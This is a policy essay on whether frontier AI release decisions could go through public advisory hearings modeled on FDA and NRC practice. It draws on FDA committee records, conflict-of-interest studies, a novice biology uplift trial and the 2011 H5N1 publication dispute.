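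In 2003 Duke Energy applied to load four test fuel assemblies containing plutonium into a reactor at its Catawba plant in South Carolina. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League used the NRC's process to challenge the application, arguing that Duke's security arrangements for the plutonium were inadequate. The league's lawyer and its expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, gained access to protected security documents, and the board heard the dispute in closed session. The commissioners limited what the league could see, ruling that it did not need some of the NRC's own documents to make its case. Duke received permission in March 2005.

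The league lost, but its own expert was able to challenge the actual security plan. An AI hearing could give the same access to a biosecurity specialist who thought Anthropic's threshold was too high.

The NRC does not always grant challengers a closed hearing. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld its refusal to hold one for San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group concerned about a possible terrorist attack on the spent-fuel storage facility at California's Diablo Canyon plant.

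The nuclear process would need two changes for AI. A model could affect people anywhere, not just those living nearby, so a law would have to limit who could bring a challenge or require that someone be appointed to argue against the developer. The penalties for leaks would also have to be at least as severe as those in the nuclear process, because a plant's operator can change the guards' routine after a leak, but a working method for making a pathogen stays dangerous.

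### The problem of timing

The Catawba case took about two years, mostly for reasons unrelated to the secrecy of the documents. The FDA's process is much faster, but its eleven-week timetable for papers with redactions may still be too slow for AI.

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.6 (2<sup>2.5/3.6</sup>) during the 2.5 months of preparation for the hearing.

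METR's figure comes largely from software tasks, so it does not show that the risk of biological weapons grows at the same rate. The graders' estimates in Anthropic's exercises rose by a factor of 1.8 between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but they were rough judgments about a few reports.

The model before the committee would not change during the 11 weeks, so the evidence about it would still be valid. The delay would matter because competitors might release stronger models in the meantime, and the developer could keep using its own model internally.

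The FDA's timetable would have been hard to apply to Mythos 5.2. To hold a hearing on the day of its release, 9 November, the agency would have had to notify Anthropic in the third week of August, before the company had released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's redacted paper would have been due around 9 September. The final decision on redactions would have come at the end of September, and under the FDA guidance a sponsor may not add new information after that decision.

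Anthropic bases its final judgment partly on tests of the release candidate, the version it expects to ship. It may not have had a release candidate in early September. The company would then have had to either describe an unfinished model or hold a finished one for about two months before releasing it. The FDA's guidance warns of a similar problem with drugs, where papers written too early may not address the issues that matter at the meeting.

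Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only 69 days after Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 came out between them. If each model needed its own hearing, the company would have to start preparing for the next hearing before the previous one had taken place.

### Ways to save time

Much of the delay comes from redaction. If a developer put everything hazardous in the annex from the start, the open paper could follow the FDA's faster schedule, with a deadline 22 business days before the meeting. That is about a month, which nearly fits within the 30 days of early access in the White House plan. At METR's rate, the frontier would move by a factor of about 1.2 in that time. But the FDA saves time on these papers by not checking them for trade secrets. An AI agency would still have to check for hazardous details, since a mistake could hurt people outside the company.

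A standing committee would also help, as long as its members passed their background checks before a model came up for review. It could meet on fixed dates, perhaps monthly, so that developers could plan their tests around the meetings.

The committee could also review a class of models together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. One hearing could have covered both. The committee would agree on which tests to run and which results would require a new hearing, and agency staff would check each later release against that list. But a later model might improve in a way that the committee did not anticipate. Mowshowitz expects such a jump eventually and doubts that Anthropic's current methods would catch it in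 advance.

A hearing on the safety framework would be easier to hold in public. The committee could have debated Anthropic's change from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" before it took effect, using almost no hazardous details. The FDA tries to publish papers on general subjects like this more than two business days before a meeting, because they contain no company secrets. The hearing's result would also apply to every later model Anthropic tested under the framework. A developer could still apply a good framework badly, so the committee would also need to look at some individual decisions.

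None of these hearings would cover the period when a developer uses a new model only inside the company. Salvador's *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main challenges for any approval system, and the process it proposes begins before training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment, so a committee could ask to see that review and the evidence behind it.

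A hearing at that stage would give the committee more influence, since the developer would not yet have built its work around the model. But it would have to be mostly closed, because the existence of an unreleased model is a valuable secret. The committee would also judge early test results, and might need to meet again before the public release.

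## Whether public advice leads to better decisions

Supporters of public AI hearings expect outside advice to improve decisions, but it is hard to test whether it has done so at the FDA. Comparing products that went before a committee with those that did not would be misleading, because the agency often consults its advisers on cases its own staff cannot agree on. Researchers have mostly counted how often the FDA follows its committees' advice.

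### How often the FDA follows a vote

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the minutes of 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. They recorded the majority vote at each meeting and looked up what the agency did next. For new drugs, they checked the result one year after the vote and again in November 2022.

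| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had done the same after a year | FDA had done the same by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| No | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight early votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. In that column, the FDA went against a "no" far more often than a "yes", but most of that gap appeared more than a year after the vote. For drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a "yes" and 700 days after a "no". A company can finish another trial in two years, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA rejected its advisers' judgment. But the agency rarely asked a committee to review the new evidence.

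The FDA agreed with the committees 86% of the time, which is much too often to be a coincidence. If it had approved the same number of drugs within a year but picked them at random, it would have agreed with them about 55% of the time.

This agreement still doesn't show that the committees influenced the FDA, since both were looking at the same trials. Moderna's flu vaccine would count as a case of agreement, even though the FDA's reviewers had found no major deficiencies in the efficacy data before the committee met. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may often persuade the FDA, or may correctly predict what it was already going to do. The FDA may also set up a committee in a way that favors the answer it wants.

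*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* partly tests that last possibility. About half of the voting members at a typical meeting are temporary, so the FDA can pick them for a particular product. The paper compares temporary and permanent members at 88 meetings. The temporary members' recommendation matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' 80.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But the FDA generally picks the permanent members too, so the comparison cannot rule out that it favors agreeable people for both groups.

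In a few cases, a committee's advice seems more likely to have influenced the FDA. One committee advised the agency to wait for more trial results before deciding whether to approve the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, and the FDA approved that use only after it had them. Committees gave similar advice about two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both without waiting.

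### The disagreements of 2025

The investment bank Jefferies counted seven committee votes in 2025 and found that the FDA went against three of them, or 43%. The rate from 2020 to 2024 was 16%, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved two cancer drugs, Zusduri and Blenrep, after negative votes, and rejected SI-6603, an injection for leg pain caused by a damaged spinal disc, after a positive one.

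Seven cases are too few to show that the FDA had become less willing to follow its advisers. If the true rate of disagreement were still 16%, three or more disagreements in seven decisions would occur about 9% of the time. A 95% confidence interval around the 43% runs from roughly 10% to 82%, so the data fit either almost no change or an agency that usually overrules its advisers. The rate was also high in 2014, when the FDA went against 7 of the 26 votes that Daval's group could compare (27%), but that did not become a trend.

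The votes may have been less reliable in 2025. An FDA insider told BioSpace that a May meeting of the cancer advisers on four applications was in "absolute chaos", partly because a hiring freeze had kept the agency from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases. The agency may have good reason to disagree with a committee that lacks the right specialists.

Sources disagree even on how many meetings took place. For 2020, Jefferies counted five, the study of temporary members counted eight, and Daval and colleagues counted 18. Daval's group included meetings without a vote and counted a day with two drugs as two meetings. It also split one 2021 meeting into six because the committee voted on six separate uses of three drugs. The study of temporary members covers only drug approvals and safety actions, and Jefferies seems to have tracked votes on individual drug applications. Lawrence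 counted 14 meetings for 2025, twice as many as Jefferies, probably because Lawrence included other kinds of committee.

Two published numbers look like mistakes. AJMC (2024) reported a fall from 50 meetings in 2012 to eight in 2021, but eight was only the number of meetings on new drugs, and the 2021 total was 18. The study of temporary members lists 35 meetings for 2021, but its five-year total is 88 and the other four years add up to 73, which leaves 15. All the counts still show that the FDA has been holding fewer meetings.

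### Aduhelm

The best-known disagreement is over Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm. The company ran two nearly identical trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. A later analysis with more data found that in one trial, people on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than people on a placebo, but it found no benefit in the other trial.

The FDA's staff disagreed about the two trials. Its neuroscience office found the successful trial persuasive and thought the failed one could be explained. The agency's statistical reviewer thought the trials contradicted each other and the evidence did not show a benefit. The public could read both opinions before the meeting. Unusually, though, the FDA had written the main briefing document jointly with Biogen, so the committee did not get the separate agency analysis it would normally compare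 with the company's.

On 6 November 2020 the committee sided with the statistician. Asked whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June 2021 for a reason the committee had never voted on. It granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. At the committee's meeting, an FDA official had said the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. Three of the advisers resigned within days of the approval, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the 2023 agreement study.

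Because the meeting was public, outsiders could see that the FDA changed its reasoning after the vote, and critics could cite both the vote and the statistician's review. Two House committees investigated and published a critical report in December 2022, although they relied heavily on internal documents they had obtained. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, restricted coverage of Aduhelm to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Daval and colleagues regard the affair as a warning that an agency damages its reputation when it overrules its advisers without adequate justification.

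It is less clear that the committee was right about the drug. Biogen ended the trial that was supposed to confirm the benefit, so nobody knows whether Aduhelm works. Two later drugs that remove amyloid did modestly slow decline in their trials, which makes the FDA's approval of Aduhelm look less strange than it did in 2021. But the committee had to answer whether Biogen had proved its case, and its judgment that Biogen had not holds up better.

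### Who speaks at the public hearing

Most people who speak at the open public hearing want the FDA to approve the drug. Leah Rand and colleagues studied 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings on drug approvals from 2015 to 2023. They found that 82% of the speakers supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*. Of the patients who had taken the drug and their relatives, 99% supported approval. The main opposition came from public health advocates, such as Public Citizen. These advocates gave 13% of the testimonies and opposed approval in 72% of them.

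Patients who speak at FDA hearings often have a conflict of interest only because the drug's sponsor paid for their travel. Rand pointed out in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025) that most patients cannot afford to travel to the FDA's headquarters on a weekday, so the sponsor pays. These patients may still describe the drug's effects honestly. The bigger problem is that patients who had a bad experience are largely missing from the hearings, and a company choosing whom to fly in has little reason to look for them. Online meetings, like the one on Moderna's vaccine, at least remove the cost of travel.

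Earlier research on the cancer drugs committee found a similar pattern. Vinay Prasad and Matthew Abola studied 28 of the committee's meetings from 2009 to 2014. Their sample was 103 speakers who had cancer or represented patient groups, according to the review *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*. Nearly a third of the speakers had financial support from companies making the drugs under review, TechNewsLit (2016) reported.

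Some speakers do not disclose these ties. The Hospitalist's *FDA can improve disclosure process* describes a study of 112 speakers at meetings on pain drugs. About 20% disclosed a conflict, another 5% had an undisclosed financial association with the sponsor that predated the meeting, and a further 13% had an undisclosed association that the researchers could not date. Almost half of the ties were therefore undisclosed, though some of those may have begun after the speaker testified.

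The experts whom companies bring to present their case have even closer ties to industry. *Researchers Find Most Expert Speakers at FDA ODAC Meetings Receive Sizable Industry* (Brennan, 2017) reported that 92.1% of these experts at cancer committee meetings had received industry payments, with a median of $35,435. But the committee members know that these experts are speaking for the company and can discount what they say.

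In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found that speakers with financial conflicts consistently gave more favorable testimony, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Most speakers without conflicts are favorable too, so the difference in support is smaller than these ratios suggest. If 80% of speakers without conflicts support a drug, an odds ratio of 3 means that about 92% of conflicted speakers do. In Rand's more recent study, speakers who disclosed a conflict were only 11% more likely to support approval.

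None of this research shows that testimony changes votes. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that her team could not link testimony to the decisions of committees or the FDA, because both also consider much other evidence. The team has begun interviewing committee members about how they use what patients tell them. The findings so far show that the hearing is a poor sample of public opinion, which matters most if members treat it as representative.

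### How the FDA handles members' conflicts

Outsiders cannot see how the FDA judges the financial interests that committee members report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). A 2012 law required the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews these interests. In 2019 the agency withdrew its older guidance, which set out a ten-step method, and by March 2026 it had not issued the guidance the law required. The FDA told the GAO that it relies on what members report and does not check other sources, which it considers unreliable or not directly relevant.

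The GAO examined the 17 meetings of the committees on opioids and other pain drugs between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings, and members missed a meeting because of a conflict 15 times. One member with a financial conflict received a waiver for the January 2025 meeting on SI-6603, one of the three products on which the FDA later went against the vote. The member owned stock worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing companies, and the FDA published the waiver 18 days before the meeting.

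The agency also gave seven members permission to take part even though a reasonable person might question their impartiality, for example because of a close relationship with someone involved. It granted 123 of these permissions across all its committees in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. Unlike waivers, the permissions are not public, and FDA officials said federal ethics rules generally prevent the agency from disclosing them.

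The auditors did not find that members with conflicts of interest had distorted the advice. They asked the FDA to set a date for the overdue guidance, publish its current method in the meantime, and explain how it screens invited speakers. The health department agreed to all three.

Research on how members vote is less consistent than research on speakers. Gentilini and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding no significant association between members' conflicts of interest and their votes. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's study of members with waivers from 1998 to 2011, which the GAO cites, found that those with ties only to the company under review were more likely to vote in its favor.

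### The peptides panel

The July 2026 panel that voted on letting specialized pharmacies make seven peptides had members with much more direct interests. The FDA had expanded the committee from three voting members for this meeting, according to DLA Piper (2026). Earlier committees, mostly university experts, had rejected several peptides as too risky. The new one included a doctor whose clinics sell peptide injections and another who charges $500 for consultations on peptides and hormones, as ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) reported.

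FDA staff raised concerns about commercial conflicts of interest before the peptide advisory panel met, according to MedEsthetics' *FDA Raises Conflict of Interest Questions on Peptide Advisory Panel* (2026). That week the agency added several experts, including academics without links to the industry (PBS's *Watch live day 2 of FDA advisory panel meeting to consider use*). Six of the eight recently appointed members still ran clinics that offered peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides to a drug compounding* (2026).

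The staff opposed all seven substances. For BPC-157, proposed as a treatment for an inflammatory bowel disease, they found only one trial of its effectiveness, which had 46 participants and was reported in a conference summary. The participants received it as an enema, but the peptide is popular as an injection. For another peptide, KPV, the staff found no human studies.

The committee backed six of the seven anyway, including BPC-157 and KPV by 8–6. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, reported that most of the "yes" votes on BPC-157 came from members who represented or advised telehealth companies, while members from academia mostly voted no. If the FDA had excluded two of the eight "yes" voters because of their business interests, the vote would have been a tie.

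Members who voted yes argued that people were already buying peptides from unregulated sellers and that a pharmacy would be safer. This is a serious argument, and a member without a financial interest could have made it. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a professor of pharmacology at Georgetown University, replied at the public hearing that a large market is a reason to study a product, not to legalize it. Because several of the people making the safety argument would profit if it prevailed, the vote is weak evidence of how convincing independent experts would have found it.

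The votes did not persuade the agency's scientists either. The health department had wanted a regulation adding some of the peptides to the list of permitted ingredients, but FDA officials warned that their staff would not support it. The department turned instead to a policy telling the FDA not to act against pharmacies that make these peptides, and the White House had reviewed a draft by late October, according to ABC News' *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's effort to ease peptides access* (2026).

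Openness made the problem easy to see but did not prevent it. The FDA published the list of participants more than three weeks before the meeting, so reporters could look up the members' businesses and compare them with the votes. Peter Lurie, the former FDA official, said a reputable panel would typically exclude people with a financial interest in the result (HealthDay's *FDA scientists warn against expanded peptide access as Kennedy reshapes advisory panel* (2026)).

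### Which of these faults an AI committee would share

Conflicts of interest among committee members would probably be worse in AI, since many experts work for developers or, like METR's staff, get model access and computing credits from them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a consultant to one of them would have a stake in nearly every review, because the model would belong to either the client or a competitor.

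Between June 2018 and late 2024, members of the FDA's cancer committee missed meetings because of conflicts of interest 57 times out of 673 invitations, or about 8%, compared with 3% for the opioid committees in a similar period. The FDA also gave cancer advisers 24 waivers, more than it gave any other drug committee. An AI agency that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might struggle to find enough advisers, but one that waived the rule freely could end up with something like the peptides panel.

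One solution is to let people with ties speak but not vote. The FDA already invites guest speakers on these terms, and they must disclose their interests but don't need a waiver to present. An engineer who used to work for a developer could explain how its safeguards fail, and members without ties would decide how much weight to give the explanation. This would work only if the voting members knew enough to ask good questions.

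An AI committee would also need a different disclosure form. The FDA's was not designed to cover computing credits or early access to an unreleased model, which can matter more to an AI researcher than a consulting fee. The fault the GAO found in the FDA's process is easier to avoid, since a new agency could publish its conflict-of-interest rules before appointing anyone.

The public hearing would probably be lopsided too. A developer could invite businesses and scientists who had benefited from early access to its model, much as drug companies fly in patients from their trials. People who might be harmed by a future biological attack do not know who they are and have no equivalent of a patient group. Advocacy groups would have to speak for them, but such groups give only about one in eight testimonies at the FDA. Rand and her coauthors recommend mandatory disclosure for FDA speakers, which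 would also help in AI but would not bring in more critics.

An AI advisory committee would also be vulnerable to an administration that wanted a particular answer. The pool of independent experts is small, so a few appointments could change the majority. For outsiders to notice this as quickly as they did with the peptides panel, the members' names, interests and votes would have to be public, even when some of the evidence was not.

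An AI committee's mistakes would also be harder to learn from. When advisers say that a drug has not been shown to work, a later trial can prove them right or wrong. If a committee decided that a model could not help build a new weapon and no attack followed, that might only mean nobody had tried. For a better check, the agency could retest the same model a year later with improved methods and publish whether the committee's conclusion still held.

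## Whether dangerous details can be separated from the reasons for a decision

The FDA can delete a vaccine's recipe from the public papers and leave the argument intact, because the recipe is not part of the evidence. Deleting the dangerous material from an AI evaluation may delete the evidence itself. For example, if specialists conclude that a model's advice on growing a pathogen would fail in practice, the surest way to check their judgment is to read the advice.

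### Results, methods and content

An AI evaluation contains results, methods and content, and a critic needs something different from each.

| | Examples | What a critic can check | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Number of testers who succeeded, scores, margins of error | Whether the conclusion follows from the numbers | Usually low |
| Methods | Tasks, prompts, time allowed, testers' experience | Whether the test was fair and hard enough | Low for the general design, higher for exact prompts |
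| Content | What the model said and what testers did with it | Whether the graders judged it correctly | Often high |

Suppose a developer reports that 4 of 10 beginners finished a task with its model and 3 of 10 finished without it, and concludes that the model gives no real help. A reader can see from the results, without any dangerous details, that the groups are too small to support that conclusion. If the report adds that the testers had one afternoon, the reader can also object, still without those details, that an attacker would have months.

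A grader might have failed one of the model's answers because of a single wrong temperature. A critic who suspects that any competent student would notice the mistake cannot argue the point without seeing the answer.

Testing methods are the hardest part to separate into what can be published and what should be withheld. Publishing the number of testers harms nobody, but a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards works for anyone who copies it. Even a list of test questions about a weapon can show which steps specialists consider most difficult. An agency would have to review this material line by line.

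### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial concerned a dangerous skill, but the team published its design and results in detail, so it is a good test of how much a reader can challenge using a public text.

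The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They got safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the biology. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

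The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was how many people completed the middle three, which the researchers called the core sequence.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
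| Completed the cell task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference among the regular attenders was statistically significant. The AI group also got further before failing. The researchers broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and in all but one case, more people in the AI group had completed the step. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models did not substantially increase completion of complex laboratory procedures but gave a modest benefit.

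Readers have plenty of information with which to dispute that conclusion. So few people finished the core sequence that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help.

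The paper also gives two estimates that point in opposite directions. In the direct comparison, the AI group's success rate on the core sequence was 0.79 times the other group's. The researchers later chose a statistical model that pools all five tasks, and its estimate is 1.32 times. The analysis code is public, so a statistician can examine the pooling and decide which estimate to believe.

Readers can also see changes to the rules. After the trial ended, but before the researchers knew who had been in which group, they cut the amount of virus needed to pass to a fifth of the original. They explained that they had given participants too little DNA to reach the first target. The paper also gives the pass marks for the other tasks, including the percentage of cells that had to be alive.

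The paper's explanation of why the models did not help more is harder to dispute. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. They may have been unable to do better, or beginners may have asked the wrong questions. People who used the models more did not do better on the cell task, but the researchers thought that more training in prompting might have helped. To find out, a critic would want to read the conversations or put the same questions to the models more skillfully. The paper's data and code sections list the trial's registration, analysis plan and code, but not the conversations.

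The design of the study did more than redaction to make this paper safe to publish. The researchers designed the tasks around harmless materials, such as a virus that does not cause disease and a laboratory strain of bacteria. They also kept the tasks separate, so that a participant who passed all five would not have made anything dangerous. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security then considered the risks of publishing the paper and approved it.

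Critics can question how well harmless materials represent the real danger. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025. A reader can raise all of these objections without having seen anything hazardous.

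### The bird flu papers of 2011

Biologists argued over withholding methods long before AI companies did. The dispute concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people but had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections by February 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

In late 2011 two research groups with US government funding submitted papers on how the virus could become more contagious. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin sent theirs to *Nature*. Each group had made a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

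The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before, and in 2005 it had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. More than 20 members wrote in a joint comment, quoted in The Scientist, that the potential harm of full publication "exceeded the benefits".

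According to the National Academies, the health department agreed with the advice, which was not binding, and passed it on. The editors would consider cutting details from the papers only if flu researchers and health officials around the world could get the full versions. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) says the government began looking for a secure way to share the full versions but still had none when the board met again in March. One obstacle was US and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

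By mid-February, the board was also under pressure to change its mind, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 29 and 30 March 2012, it held a closed meeting with the authors, flu experts and security officials. The members read revised papers, saw unpublished data and heard a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

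NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm soon, because the mutated viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One author had clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The majority also thought the data could help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature, and worried that withholding it would damage international cooperation.

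The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the research. They thought his virus appeared as dangerous as the natural strain, which often kills people. They also doubted the data would soon help officials, since viruses in nature might evolve differently.

Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that on 20 April the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the health secretary agreed that both papers should appear in full. The journals published the revised versions.

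People who favor openness can point out that most of the experts stopped wanting to hide the details once they had better information, and that a redacted paper would have kept useful data from officials watching for the virus. People who favor withholding can reply that a third of the voting members still objected, and that nobody tried the original compromise because the government never built a system for sharing the full papers. Even the majority said that instructions for a virus both lethal and airborne should not be published.

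The board changed its advice after learning new facts and finding out that restricted access was unavailable, so the case cannot show which mattered more. It is weak evidence that methods and conclusions are inseparable, because the board had identified what to remove. It is better evidence that an agency should arrange restricted access before it starts redacting. Arranging this access for an AI hearing would be easier if only a committee, a reviewer and a few critics needed the details, and harder if hospitals or vaccine makers could also use them to prepare for an attack.

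Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that one member, Michael Osterholm, later complained that the organizers had stacked the March meeting in favor of publication. Outsiders had not attended, so they had little basis for judging the complaint.

### Where the separation fails

Sometimes the result itself is dangerous. Scientists did not know whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals until the ferret experiments showed that it could. The board wanted that conclusion published as a warning, but an attacker would also have learned from it that creating such a strain was possible.

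If a committee announced that a model had found a way to disable a particular brand of insulin pump, hackers would know where to look even without the code. The agency could describe the target more vaguely, or wait to announce the finding until the manufacturer had fixed the flaw. The number of beginners who completed a general laboratory task is much safer to publish because it does not reveal a new method of attack.

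Separate facts can also be dangerous when combined. Fouchier's group found five genetic changes that were enough to let the H5N1 virus spread between ferrets. The Congressional Research Service noted that each change had already turned up in natural H5N1 viruses. An official checking the changes one at a time might have found nothing to remove, because the new information was that this combination worked.

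In an AI committee's review, details that are harmless on their own could be dangerous when combined across several documents. A developer's paper might identify a step its model handles well, while an independent review describes the type of equipment and a speaker at the public hearing mentions a supplier. Someone would have to compare each new document with everything already public, including papers from earlier hearings. The FDA's check for trade secrets is simpler, since the agency mostly has to decide whether a passage would reveal something that one company keeps private.

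Dangerous details are hardest to separate from the reasons for a decision when experts disagree about the dangerous step itself. The biosecurity board's members disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do, and readers needed his data to decide who was right. With a redacted paper, the public would have known about the disagreement but could not have judged the arguments. An AI committee would face the same problem if its members disagreed about whether a flaw in a model's plan for a weapon would make the plan fail or would be easy to fix.

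The agency could then test the disputed skill on something harmless, as Hong and colleagues did, and publish the outcome. But their paper appeared six months after the trial ended, and a developer would not want to wait that long. It would be faster for members to state publicly how many of them thought the flaw was fatal and how confident they were.

Many disagreements about AI decisions do not depend on dangerous details, so a committee could debate them in public. The outside reviewers' doubts about the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 are one example. The reasons for a decision are most likely to be inseparable from dangerous details when a model is close to a dangerous threshold and the decision depends on one or two technical judgments. People would also most want an explanation in those cases.

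### What the law now allows

To keep hazardous details private, an agency must be able to close the meeting and withhold the documents. Different laws govern these two steps.

Under section 14.27, as published on FindLaw, the FDA may close part of an advisory committee meeting only if that part is devoted to a subject on the agency's list, and danger to the public is not on the list.

The FDA's grounds for withholding papers, in the eCFR, are not much more helpful.

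| Ground | Difficulty for hazardous AI details |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Protects a company's business, not public safety |
| National defense (section 20.65) | Requires the government to classify the information formally |
| Danger to someone's life or safety (section 20.64) | Covers only records compiled for law enforcement |
| Internal records that would help people break the law (section 20.66) | Rests on an interpretation the Supreme Court has since rejected |
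| Protection under another law (section 20.67) | Requires a law that covers these details |

*Milner v. Department of the Navy* began when a resident of the Puget Sound area in Washington State asked the Navy for maps and data on explosives stored at a local base. The Navy refused because the information could help someone attack the base. For 30 years, courts had let agencies withhold such records under FOIA's second exemption, which concerns an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices". The Supreme Court (2011) held that this exemption covers only matters such as hiring, discipline and pay.

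The justices accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in keeping the maps private. They said the Navy could try other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one, according to the Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*. An AI agency could be in the same position if it held a dangerous transcript that no specific law protected.

Classification is the most obvious existing option. The executive order that the Justice Department describes covers weapons of mass destruction and weaknesses in infrastructure, so the most dangerous biological and cyber details could qualify. But everyone who saw them would need a clearance. Classification did not suit the Navy's maps either, because local police and firefighters needed them in case of an accident.

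A developer could instead claim a transcript as confidential commercial information. That might work for the company's own tests, but the exemption covers only information from outside the federal government. If government testers found a way past the model's safeguards, they would have difficulty using the exemption to withhold it.

The law-enforcement exemption is less certain. Justice Samuel Alito argued in *Milner* that law enforcement includes preventing crimes, but no other justice joined his opinion. A court might not accept that reviewing a commercial product is law enforcement. In 2008 an appeals court refused to read the exemption's phrase "any individual" as covering a group as large as the troops and civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside because of a new law, so it is unclear whether a threat to the whole population would count.

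Agencies can sometimes close a meeting for other reasons. NIH's *Notice of Meeting* (December 2011) closed a meeting of the biosecurity board under an exemption for information whose premature release would interfere with a planned government action. This exemption could protect an AI committee's discussion until the agency made its decision, but it would be a poor basis for keeping a method secret for years.

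The 2015 law that the White House cited when it withheld its AI review framework may already protect some cyber details. Even if a court agreed, the law would do little to protect a biological method.

### What a new law would need

Congress has filled a similar gap before. In December 2011, nine months after *Milner*, it let the Defense Department withhold "critical infrastructure security information", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The nuclear regulator can also protect unclassified information about plant security, and its advisory committee on reactor safety closes parts of some meetings.

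*Report on Closed Portions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Hackett, 2013) lists every closed session the full committee held in just over a year. The sessions totaled 4.8 hours across three meetings and covered subjects including reactor cooling and cybersecurity. The committee closed them to protect security information and companies' proprietary information, though the report does not give the time spent on each. An advisory committee can evidently discuss unclassified but dangerous information in private without closing most of its work.

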